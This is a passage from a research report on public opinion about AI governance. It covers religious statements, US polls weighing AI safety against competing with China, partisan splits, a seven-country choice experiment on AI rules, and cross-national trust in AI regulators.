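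Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu leaders have taken part in joint statements on AI. The Rome Call for AI Ethics began in 2020 as a pledge by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others to follow principles such as transparency and impartiality. The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organization led by the scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah, joined in January 2023. In July 2024, representatives of 11 religious traditions met in Hiroshima, where the event ended with another signing of the Rome Call. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* reports that participants emphasized what AI could do for peace more than the threat of catastrophe.

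| Statement | Restraint within countries | Agreement between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Francis's peace message, 2024 | Yes | Yes, a binding treaty on AI |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | Yes, through oversight and regulation | In part, through a ban on some weapons and a role for international bodies |
| Southern Baptist resolution, 2023 | A general call for care | No |
| Rome Call, signed in Hiroshima in 2024 | Voluntary principles | No treaty |
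| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Yes, on automated self-improvement | Yes, a treaty on nuclear systems and a coordinated slowdown |

The statements that call for the most international cooperation come from the Catholic Church, which has members in almost every country, or from a meeting it hosted. The Southern Baptists, whose organization is American, call for none. This fits the idea that ties across borders encourage support for common rules, but a handful of statements cannot establish it. The Vatican also has its own diplomatic service and has long supported arms control, which could explain its position even if shared faith does not affect ordinary members' views.

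### Whether believers follow their leaders

Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment offers a useful comparison, because researchers studied how Americans reacted to it. *The Francis Effect*, a survey later that year, found that 35 percent of American Catholics and 17 percent of all Americans said the pope's position had influenced their views on global warming. However, people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and admirers of the pope may have wanted to give him credit.

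In *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (2017), Schuldt and colleagues showed some participants a picture of the pope before asking their opinions. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. However, people can regard something as a moral issue without supporting a treaty on it.

Politics can also override a religious message. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), by Li and colleagues, used national surveys from before and after the encyclical. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while the reverse was true among conservatives. Conservative Catholics, caught between their church and their political allies, tended to give the pope less credibility on the subject. The researchers did not control who heard of the encyclical, so people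 with strong opinions may have been more likely to notice it.

Catholic Republicans could face the same conflict over AI. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, August 2026) quotes Trump as saying that America must be the leading AI superpower, while the pope wants AI "disarmed". If the climate results carry over, some of these Catholics will discount what the pope says, and his message will mainly strengthen the views of people who already wanted limits. Greminger, who directs a security policy centre in Geneva, cites the Rome Declaration as a sign that concern about extreme risks is converging, but he expects rivals to cooperate out of self-preservation rather than faith.

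The American surveys on moral advice took place after the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warned against putting technology in the place of God. In those surveys, the people who prayed and attended services most were the most likely to consult a chatbot. This does not show that they ignored the warning, because fewer than 60 percent of the participants were Christian, many of those were presumably Protestant, and a person can ask a chatbot for advice without treating it as a god.

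## How Americans weigh AI safety against staying ahead of China

Party loyalty may lead some Catholic Republicans to discount the pope's message on AI. It also divides Americans over how much it matters to stay ahead of China, though they are less divided over safety. Most say they want the government to keep AI under control, and most also want the United States to lead in developing it. Which they put first depends a good deal on how a pollster describes the choice.

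### An early experiment on the arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment with 2,000 American adults from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Everyone first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of these messages:

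- **Nationalist:** Military and technology leaders argued that the government should spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. An official's leaked memo compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- **War risk:** "Prominent thinkers" warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk called national competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
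- **Common humanity:** Participants read the same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but thought that people could also create AI "for the good of the world".

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include joint research or common safety standards.

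| Message | Agreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | −.06 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% | −.03 |
| War risk | 46% | 50% | −.12 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% | −.01 |

The only statistically significant effect was that the war-risk message weakened support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27 percent, but the share of people who supported it fell by only three percentage points.

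The 27 percent appears to be a relative fall in the average answer. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and gave people who answered "don't know" the overall average. The average was about 0.61 without a message and 0.45 with the war-risk message. The drop is 27 percent of 0.61, but only about 4 percent of the full scale. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5 percent.

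There is also some reason to doubt the effect is real. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no message had any effect, at least one comparison would have roughly a one-in-four chance of looking significant. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but had no clear effect. Musk's quotation may have made the difference, since he blamed competition between countries while Hawking spoke about AI in general.

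The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. The experiment could not measure the effect of mentioning an arms race, because every group read about one, including the group given no message. It compared only different ways of elaborating on the race. With about 500 people in each group, it could also easily have missed a change of 0.1 points in the average answer.

### Wanting both investment and cooperation

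Support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost uncorrelated across the whole sample, with a correlation of −.05. If people had seen the two as opposites, those who supported one would usually have rejected the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people did not see the policies as mutually exclusive.

It is coherent to support both policies. During the Cold War, the United States built nuclear weapons while negotiating limits on them with the Soviet Union. But some respondents may have agreed with both statements out of habit, which would hide a real opposition between the policies. The correlation between support for the two was somewhat more negative among people who had read the war-risk message, perhaps because the message presented competition as the danger.

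Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation favoured more military investment. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation, because if the two answers were almost unrelated, the share should be close to half, as it is in the whole sample. The 29 percent may cover only one of the two levels of agreement.

On average, respondents saw a 48 percent chance that the United States and China could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values. The average was 40 percent for cooperation on preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy.

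### An American lead and a Chinese lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 percent gave the highest answer when asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 38 percent did when asked how concerned they would be if China led. Answers to the two questions were related to knowledge of AI in different ways.

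People who considered themselves more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, even after RAND accounted for sex, education and age, but they were not clearly more worried about Chinese leadership. If people feared a Chinese lead because of what AI can do, that worry should vary with how familiar they are with AI. RAND therefore infers that the worry comes from people's view of China and not from fear of AI. People more familiar with AI may value American leadership more because they see more to gain from the technology.

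The inference is plausible but indirect. RAND says that familiarity with AI made no difference to worry about China, yet describes its chart as showing a slight positive correlation. People also rated their own familiarity, and using ChatGPT every day doesn't teach anyone much about military AI. A more direct test would be to ask people how they would feel if China led in batteries, or if Japan led in AI. Concern about China also doesn't keep Americans away from its products. RAND notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app on both main app stores after its release in January 2025.

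Many Americans think China is already ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent said the United States was. Another 18 percent thought they were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Americans had a similar impression in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked half their participants to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Fifty-three percent rated China's as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent for American research.

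Believing that the United States is behind China could make people more anxious to catch up. It could also make them see less downside to stricter rules, because they don't think the country has a lead to lose.

### How the question changes the majority

Whether most Americans appear to want an AI race or reject one depends on which answers a pollster counts. Pew Research Center found that 43 percent, less than a majority, thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. Adding those who said "somewhat important" raises the total to 77 percent.

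The available answers matter too. The American Compass AI and China Survey, for which YouGov interviewed 1,000 people in May 2026, let respondents reject the idea of a race. One option was that AI is not a "race" and that everyone benefits from technological progress. A quarter chose it, while half said that winning was very or somewhat important. (The summary of the results gives 54 percent, but the main text and chart both give 50.)

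People can also rate two goals as important without choosing between them. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, that asked about several goals for the government. About 80 percent of respondents thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with countries like China. These ratings do not show how much of a lead people would give up to keep AI under human control.

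CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, found that most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Yet Americans also generally wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it. People who hold both views may think China should slow down even more, or they may have been thinking of chatbots when answering one question and weapons when answering the other.

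When a poll makes respondents choose between priorities, they have less room to favor all of them. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid development by about four to one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes two polls by Change Research, a polling company, whose questions also included possible downsides of stricter rules. In an older example reported by TIME, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,040 people in late June 2024.

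| Who ran or commissioned the poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is for the United States to lead in developing and using AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% answered 6 or higher |
| American Compass, May 2026 | How important it is to win the AI race, with the option that AI is not a race | 50% very or somewhat important, 25% not a race |
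| Associated Press and NORC, 2026 | How important several government goals are | About 80% highly important for human control, slightly under half for competing with China |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks to the United States, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| AIPI, June 2024 | Using America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and tests, or building it as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China | 50% restrictions, 23% speed |
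| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the United States may lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |

Respondents favoured caution in all the forced-choice questions, but not all of those questions set safety against rivalry with China. In another AIPI question, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter could choose it out of hostility to China. The cautious option in the Fox News question also mentioned risks to the United States, so a nationalist could easily accept it.

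The Change Research questions come closer to a real trade-off because respondents have to accept the risk of a loss, but the poll does not describe the consequences of losing. Support might fall if respondents were told that China would gain a military advantage, or rise if they were told that unsafe AI could cause a disaster in the United States. In the March 2025 poll, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow Chinese AI down. As Swartz points out, a voter can value the lead and still put rules first.

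Americans may still support AI regulation after hearing arguments against it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties ultimately favoured five AI rules that Congress was considering. Majorities of both parties also favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. There is little other American evidence on support for a specific agreement between countries, and a general treaty may be easier to support than a deal with China.

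Several of the polls' sponsors had an interest in the result. AIPI advocates a more cautious path for AI, and American Compass wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants to protect copyright, commissioned another poll with a similar result (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Sponsors can choose wording that suits them and decide which results to publish.

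The preference for caution does not depend on these sponsors. Fox News, which does not campaign for AI safety, also found it. The Associated Press and NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent. It is less certain how strong the preference would remain if people saw what they would have to give up for safety. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a newer survey of 1,007 likely voters, includes the full text of every question.

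### Party differences

Republicans and Democrats differ more about China than about whether AI needs rules. The table combines results from Pew, American Compass, the Associated Press poll and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults.

| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew) | 54% | 34% |
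| Winning the AI race is very important (American Compass) | 49% | 21% |
| AI is developing too fast (Associated Press and NORC) | About half | About three-quarters |
| Keeping America's technological edge over China is a very important goal (Chicago Council) | 68% | 57% |
| American companies should not sell sensitive technology to China (Chicago Council) | 83% | 56% |
| The United States should pursue friendly cooperation with China (Chicago Council) | 33% | 66% |
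| Working with China on common concerns is very important (Chicago Council) | 23% | 66% |

Most Democrats want a technological edge over China, and most also want to cooperate with it. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to want the edge, and only a third of them favour friendly cooperation. An AI safety agreement could therefore lose support because it involves China, even among Republicans who favour its rules.

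The parties are closer on domestic rules. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it in the Change Research polls, including when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow party or age and differed more by expectations about jobs. People who feared job losses were also more pessimistic about AI's other effects. Lundgren and Tallberg also found across seven countries that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI.

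Opinion on China has also changed too quickly for national identity to be a likely explanation. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Democrats who preferred friendly cooperation rose from 47 to 66 percent, and their support for banning sensitive technology sales fell from 78 to 56 percent. Democrats' attachment to their country probably did not fall much in that year, but a Republican president took office and raised tariffs on Chinese goods.

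The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that Democrats were unwilling to give Donald Trump the benefit of the doubt on competition with China. It also points to higher prices from tariffs and to Democrats' growing concern with problems at home. Reluctance to trust Trump involves party identity, while concern about prices is mainly about material interest. Independents changed in the same direction as Democrats, which prices explain more easily than party loyalty does.

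Party also affects confidence in the government that would enforce AI rules. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 36 percent of voters had at least some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 57 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Democrats who want strict rules may hesitate to let the current government write them.

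### The missing measure of national identity

None of these polls reports separate results for people with stronger and weaker national identities. Suppose three people tell Pew that American leadership in AI is extremely important. The first thinks the United States should dominate other countries, the second fears Chinese cyberattacks, and the third works for an American chip company. Pew would record the same answer for all three, although only the first has a nationalist reason.

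Age and party are poor substitutes for a direct measure of national attachment. Fifty-six percent of Americans aged 65 or over told Pew Research Center that leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Older people may be more attached to the nation, but they also lived through the Cold War, follow different news and have less to fear from AI in the job market. Republicans may care more about leading because they are more nationalist or because their president calls AI a race.

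American Compass found that 58 percent of Americans would ban all sales of AI chips to China. Asked for the best argument for restrictions, 44 percent of those supporters chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17 percent chose the argument that the two countries are in a race and anything that helps China hurts the United States. The survey also asked whether Americans could deal with Chinese companies while avoiding China's military, and 70 percent of respondents thought the Communist Party controlled both.

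These answers suggest that security concerns matter more than the wish to be ahead for its own sake. But people may give the reason that sounds most respectable, and the argument about danger also refers to a disliked out-group. Opposing chip sales did not mean opposing all cooperation. Among people who took the tougher position on all three of the survey's main China questions, 55 percent still wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation at his summit with Xi Jinping, and 24 percent wanted him to take a hard line. This resembles the weak correlation that Zhang and Dafoe found eight years earlier.

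### Messages about a Chinese threat

America's New Majority Project, a conservative pollster, asked the same people twice whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Support rose from 19 to 33 percent after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, but two-thirds still did not choose the fastest approach. The poll is at least two years old, and people who are asked a question again right after hearing about a threat may think the pollster expects a new answer.

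Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, used a stronger design, although they did not ask about AI. In September 2023, they randomly assigned 3,335 Democrats and Republicans to read either a warning about China or no message. The warning described a growing risk of conflict and China's military ambitions, theft of information and subsidies for its own companies. Those who read it were told that it came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts.

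The warning, whatever its source, increased support in both parties for tougher policies toward China, including higher military spending, less trade and restrictions on scientific exchange. Biden's warning increased support for restricting scientific exchange more among Democrats than among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between the parties. The warning did not make people significantly more likely to see China as a threat, so it may have worked mainly by reminding them of a belief they already held.

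Yeung and Xu also tested whether a common enemy made Americans feel closer to one another, and found that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other as much as before on all four measures. If the warning had worked by making people think of themselves as Americans first and partisans second, they would probably have disliked each other less. This evidence against an explanation based on national identity is only indirect, because a person can feel more American and still dislike the other party.

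The result on scientific exchange is the most relevant to AI. Researchers would need such exchange to share safety tests with Chinese colleagues, so a warning about China could weaken support for cooperation on safety. Such a warning's effect on support for domestic AI rules is harder to predict. Some people might want fewer rules to move faster, while others might want stricter security at AI companies to stop China from stealing their models.

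No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly presented AI development as a race to some Americans and not to others, then measured their support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the rules themselves and did not name a rival. Presenting AI as a race might have little effect, since many Americans in both groups would already have heard that framing from politicians and companies.

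Who warns about China may also matter more now than it did in 2023. In a 2019 experiment, Myrick found signs that a warning about China from the Trump administration pushed the parties further apart (*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, 2021). Yeung and Xu think they found no such division because Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the Chinese threat by the time of their survey. Much of that agreement was gone by 2025, so a warning from Trump that AI safety rules would help China might again persuade Republicans more than Democrats.

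## Whom publics trust to govern AI: their own state, a rival or an international body

American polls about beating China usually leave open who would write the rules for AI, which could be Congress, technology companies, the European Union (EU) or a body that includes China. People who agree that AI needs limits may still disagree about whom to trust to set them. National identity could affect this choice more than it affects the desire for safety, because the choice is whether to give power to one's own country or to outsiders.

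### Choosing between proposals in seven countries

In the experiment that opened this report, Lundgren and Tallberg showed each of 14,239 people nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, except that the two proposals in a pair were never identical.

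The main statistic is the marginal mean, the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, whatever the proposals' other features. Suppose people choose one proposal from each of 100 pairs. In 22 pairs both proposals aim at safety, in 22 both aim at innovation, and 56 pairs contain one of each, so there are 100 proposals of each kind. People have to choose 22 safety proposals from the all-safety pairs. If they also choose safety in 34 of the 56 mixed pairs, they have chosen 56 of the 100 safety proposals, and the marginal mean is 56 percent for safety and 44 percent for innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg found about the same 12-point difference across the seven countries.

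This difference understates how often people chose safety when only one of the two proposals was for safety, because pairs with the same purpose always split evenly. In the 56 mixed pairs, people chose safety 61 percent of the time. The pooled preference for international over national rules was only about 3 points. By the same arithmetic, people chose the international proposal roughly 53 percent of the time when the other was national.

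The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a proposal. A minus sign means they preferred the alternative, and "n.s." marks estimates too small to distinguish from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
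| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Chinese respondents cared most about who would write the rules, and they preferred governments to firms. Because governments negotiate treaties, this preference could partly offset the Chinese dislike of international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that one feature of a proposal changed the effect of another, so it is reasonable to add their estimates together. On that basis, Chinese respondents would choose an international proposal written by governments about 6 percentage points more often than a national one written by firms. A proposal that combined safety, government authorship and international rules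 would win about 54 percent of the time in China and 60 percent in the United States.

The preference for international rules also depended on what the rules covered. Across all seven countries, it was 5.0 points for warfare, 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. People may see more need for common rules where one country's systems can harm another's citizens.

The estimates for the United Kingdom, India and South Africa are less precise than those for China and the United States. Few people with little education took part in the first three countries, so the researchers counted some of them about 16 or 17 times as heavily as an average respondent. South Africans may therefore not really prefer international rules more than Britons do. About 39 percent of all respondents failed a demanding attention check, but leaving them out made the preferences slightly stronger.

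### Competitive position or identity

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Chinese and American respondents were less favorable toward international rules because their countries lead in AI. But because both countries share that lead, it cannot explain why their publics differ by 4.4 points, slightly more than the 3.8 points between Americans and Germans. Both differences are much larger than chance would normally produce.

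Competitive position also does not predict how the other countries rank in support for international rules. The index that Lundgren and Tallberg use places Germany, India and the United Kingdom among the top ten AI powers, but not Brazil or South Africa. Yet Indians favoured international rules at least as much as Brazilians did. Lundgren and Tallberg's explanation could still be right if only the two leading countries have enough to lose.

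People's attitudes may also depend on whether they think their country is ahead in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy, clear majorities in 11 countries thought China was ahead of the United States. Pew Research Center reported that Americans who have a view also tend to put China first. If Chinese people agree, they have a lead to protect, while Americans have some reason to want limits on both countries. This would explain why the Chinese were more reluctant than Americans, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask who was ahead.

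A larger share of people unwilling to give up sovereignty would not explain why Chinese respondents preferred national rules, unless internationalist attitudes work differently in China. As mentioned earlier, respondents without such attitudes had essentially no preference between national and international rules, so we would expect even a country made up entirely of them to have no preference. The United States, where internationalist views were less common than in Brazil or India, did have no preference. Comparing internationalists with other respondents within each country would show whether these attitudes work differently in China.

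Respondents who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government rules over rules made by firms. But trust in government was almost uncorrelated with internationalism (.01), so people who trust their own state are generally no less willing to cooperate with others. Respondents who trusted the United Nations more had a slightly stronger preference for international rules.

Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three choices, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour government rules more than people on the right. They measured ideology with questions about equal incomes, public ownership of business and the government's duty to provide for people. None of these concerns the nation, so the result does not rule out an effect of nationalism on the political right.

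### Trust in named governments

People may react differently when a survey names the countries involved than when it asks about regulation at an "international level." The political scientist Xiaojun Li ran parallel surveys in the United States and China that named specific countries. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that people in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

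In *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2025) argued that people trust their own country more than others, and that the gap is larger for countries they see as hostile or untrustworthy. Social identity theory and research on enemy images would predict this. But people can reach the same ranking without group loyalty, because a government has some reason to protect its own citizens and a rival may have reason to use the rules against them. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticize their government in a survey.

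Comparisons with countries outside the rivalry help separate these explanations. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted each of four possible regulators to manage the use of AI effectively. The table, based on Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) and the rest of the same study, gives the share of people who trusted each one in the median country, which has as many countries above it as below.

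| Regulator | Trust (median) | Distrust (median) | Trust among Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| EU | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Americans trusted the EU almost exactly as much as their own country, and trusted both far more than China. These figures match Li's ranking, but they are stronger evidence of distrust toward a rival than of favoritism toward one's own country.

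People in some countries do not trust their own state more than other authorities to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* found that only 22 percent of Greeks trusted their country to do so, compared with 89 percent of Indians. About four in ten Greeks trusted the EU. Because Greece belongs to the EU, Greeks may see it partly as their own group, but national loyalty would still lead them to trust Greece more. They probably consider the EU more competent.

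People also do not generally distrust foreign powers just because they are foreign. At least six in ten Kenyans and Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI, and more people in both countries trusted China than distrusted it. In Indonesia and South Africa, people trusted China more than the United States. In Japan, only 7 percent trusted China. This pattern could mean that hostility depends on a specific rivalry, but it could equally mean that people judge a foreign power by how it has treated their country.

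Many respondents may have been judging the country in general rather than its ability to regulate AI. Among Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57 percent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the corresponding shares were 55 and 21 percent. Few people know much about Chinese or American AI law, so they may have nothing else to base an answer on.

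Political identity seems to matter too. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent on the left. Dutch people on the left were more likely than those on the right to trust the EU (85 versus 61 percent). Europeans who support right-wing populist parties tended to trust the United States more than other Europeans did, and the EU less. Their greater trust in the United States suggests that nationalism does not make people distrust regulators simply for being foreign. These voters may have seen President Donald Trump's government as a political ally.

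This does not necessarily contradict Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that ideology made little difference. Pew asked people to place themselves on the left or right, which can reflect views on immigration and the nation as well as on economics. Pew also named the regulators, and a Spaniard on the right can have no general preference between national and international rules but still have strong views about rules from Washington or Brussels.

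Similarly, Brazilians preferred international AI rules in the experiment, but only about a third or fewer trusted the EU to regulate AI. Brazil has a say in rules that many countries agree on, but not in EU rules. Trust in the EU is therefore a poor guide to how people outside Europe would see a global AI body.

### How stable these rankings are

Opinions of the U.S. and China have changed since Pew asked whom people trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), based on surveys in three dozen countries from February to May that year, also reports that more people had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Trump. If trust in regulators still follows general opinion, the 10-point American lead over China may have shrunk or disappeared. National identities rarely change so much in a year, so changes in leaders and policies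 are a more likely cause.

A government can also be the most trusted regulator even if only a minority trust it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67 percent of 5,119 American adults distrusted the government to regulate AI. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua, citing Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, puts trust in the American government to regulate AI responsibly at 31 percent, the lowest of any country compared, against an average of 54 percent. Both results indicate less trust than Pew's 44 percent from March 2025, but differences in wording and timing make it hard to tell how much trust has fallen.

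Party loyalty affects Americans' trust in their own country to regulate AI, as it affects their opinion of China. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 percent of Republicans and those who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. A Republican was president at the time, so this trust may largely be trust in whoever governs the country.

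Some people are more trusting of everyone. Li found that people who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation were more trusting of a wide range of actors, including the rival. Pew's results are similar. In Mexico, 56 percent of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32 percent of those who were mainly concerned. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits could help close the trust gap between rivals. The surveys do not show that such messages would work, because optimism about AI and trust in foreign governments could both come from a generally trusting outlook or a habit of giving high ratings. And if a message raised trust in every government equally, the gap between people's trust in their own government and in the rival's would remain.

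### When an AI system has a nationality

People can associate both an AI system and its regulator with a particular country. In the Public First poll, many people thought China had the most capable AI, but South China Morning Post's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that they trusted it less than rival systems. They may distrust it because it is Chinese, or because of what they know about Chinese systems, such as censorship or where the data go.

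*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* describes an experiment that separated the effect of an AI model's origin from that of its quality by changing only the label. Participants judged a model that supposedly came from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, whose members publish software for anyone to use and modify. The model's performance was the same in all three conditions, so people who judged only performance should have given it the same rating.

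The open-source label gives researchers a baseline for separating a bonus for the home country from a penalty for the rival. Suppose people rated the model 7 out of 10 with the domestic label, 6 with the open-source label and 4 with the rival label. The domestic label would have added 1 point and the rival label would have taken away 2. Without the open-source label, the researchers would have seen only a gap of 3 points. This assumes that people see open-source software as neutral, but some may like it because outsiders can inspect it, and others may think it amateurish.

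The experiment was part of a larger project on techno-nationalism, the habit of treating technology as a measure of national strength and judging it by its origin. The researchers also examined social media discussions of a sanctioned domestic hardware maker, a prominent foreign AI agent and a popular domestic one. Users extended their complaints about foreign mistreatment from the sanctions dispute to the foreign AI, but discussed the domestic AI as a breakthrough and a source of pride. In a separate preregistered experiment, messages about a threat to the nation's technology made people feel less positive about the foreign system. The researchers conclude that people judge AI partly by the country it represents.

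A country label can also give people useful information. Someone who learns that a chatbot comes from a rival country may reasonably infer that the rival's government could read their messages, even if the chatbot's answers are excellent. To isolate the effect of identity, researchers would have to tell participants where each system stores data and which laws apply to it. They would also need to measure how people respond to a system as well as how much they say they trust it. In the earlier experiment in which Americans debated a chatbot, people who thought it was Chinese trusted its intentions less, but it changed their opinions about as much as it changed other participants' opinions.

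### Why Shanghai users preferred Chinese tools

In 20 interviews in Shanghai, 17 people preferred Chinese AI tools, for various reasons. They rarely gave technical ones, according to Melbourne Asia Review, and some spoke openly about national feeling. A schoolteacher said that choosing the Chinese chatbot Doubao over ChatGPT "feels like supporting our own team". She was proud that China had its own AI, even if it performed no better.

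Other explanations were practical. An office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she could seek legal protection there, whereas she would not know whom to call if it leaked in the United States. She also thought foreign systems did not understand Chinese society. That view may reflect a sense of belonging, but Chinese developers may also have put more work into the language and local references their customers use.

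Access is another likely reason. During the interviews, from January to March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China, so people there needed a workaround to use them. People may grow to like a tool because it is easy to access and later describe that preference as patriotic. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also just become famous worldwide, which may have made national pride unusually prominent in those months.

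Some interviewees changed tools when the risk changed. A graduate student preferred DeepSeek because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she used ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer found ChatGPT more trustworthy on political subjects because Chinese systems avoided naming any of the government's real faults. Their trust seems to have depended on which government could hurt them, not on nationality alone.

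The researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts and an open call online, and all of them already used AI regularly, so 17 out of 20 is not an estimate of the share of Chinese people who prefer domestic tools. A larger study could give people free access to a Chinese and an American system that were equally good in Chinese, then record which they chose for work, private matters and political questions.

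### Support for military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous defence system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom.

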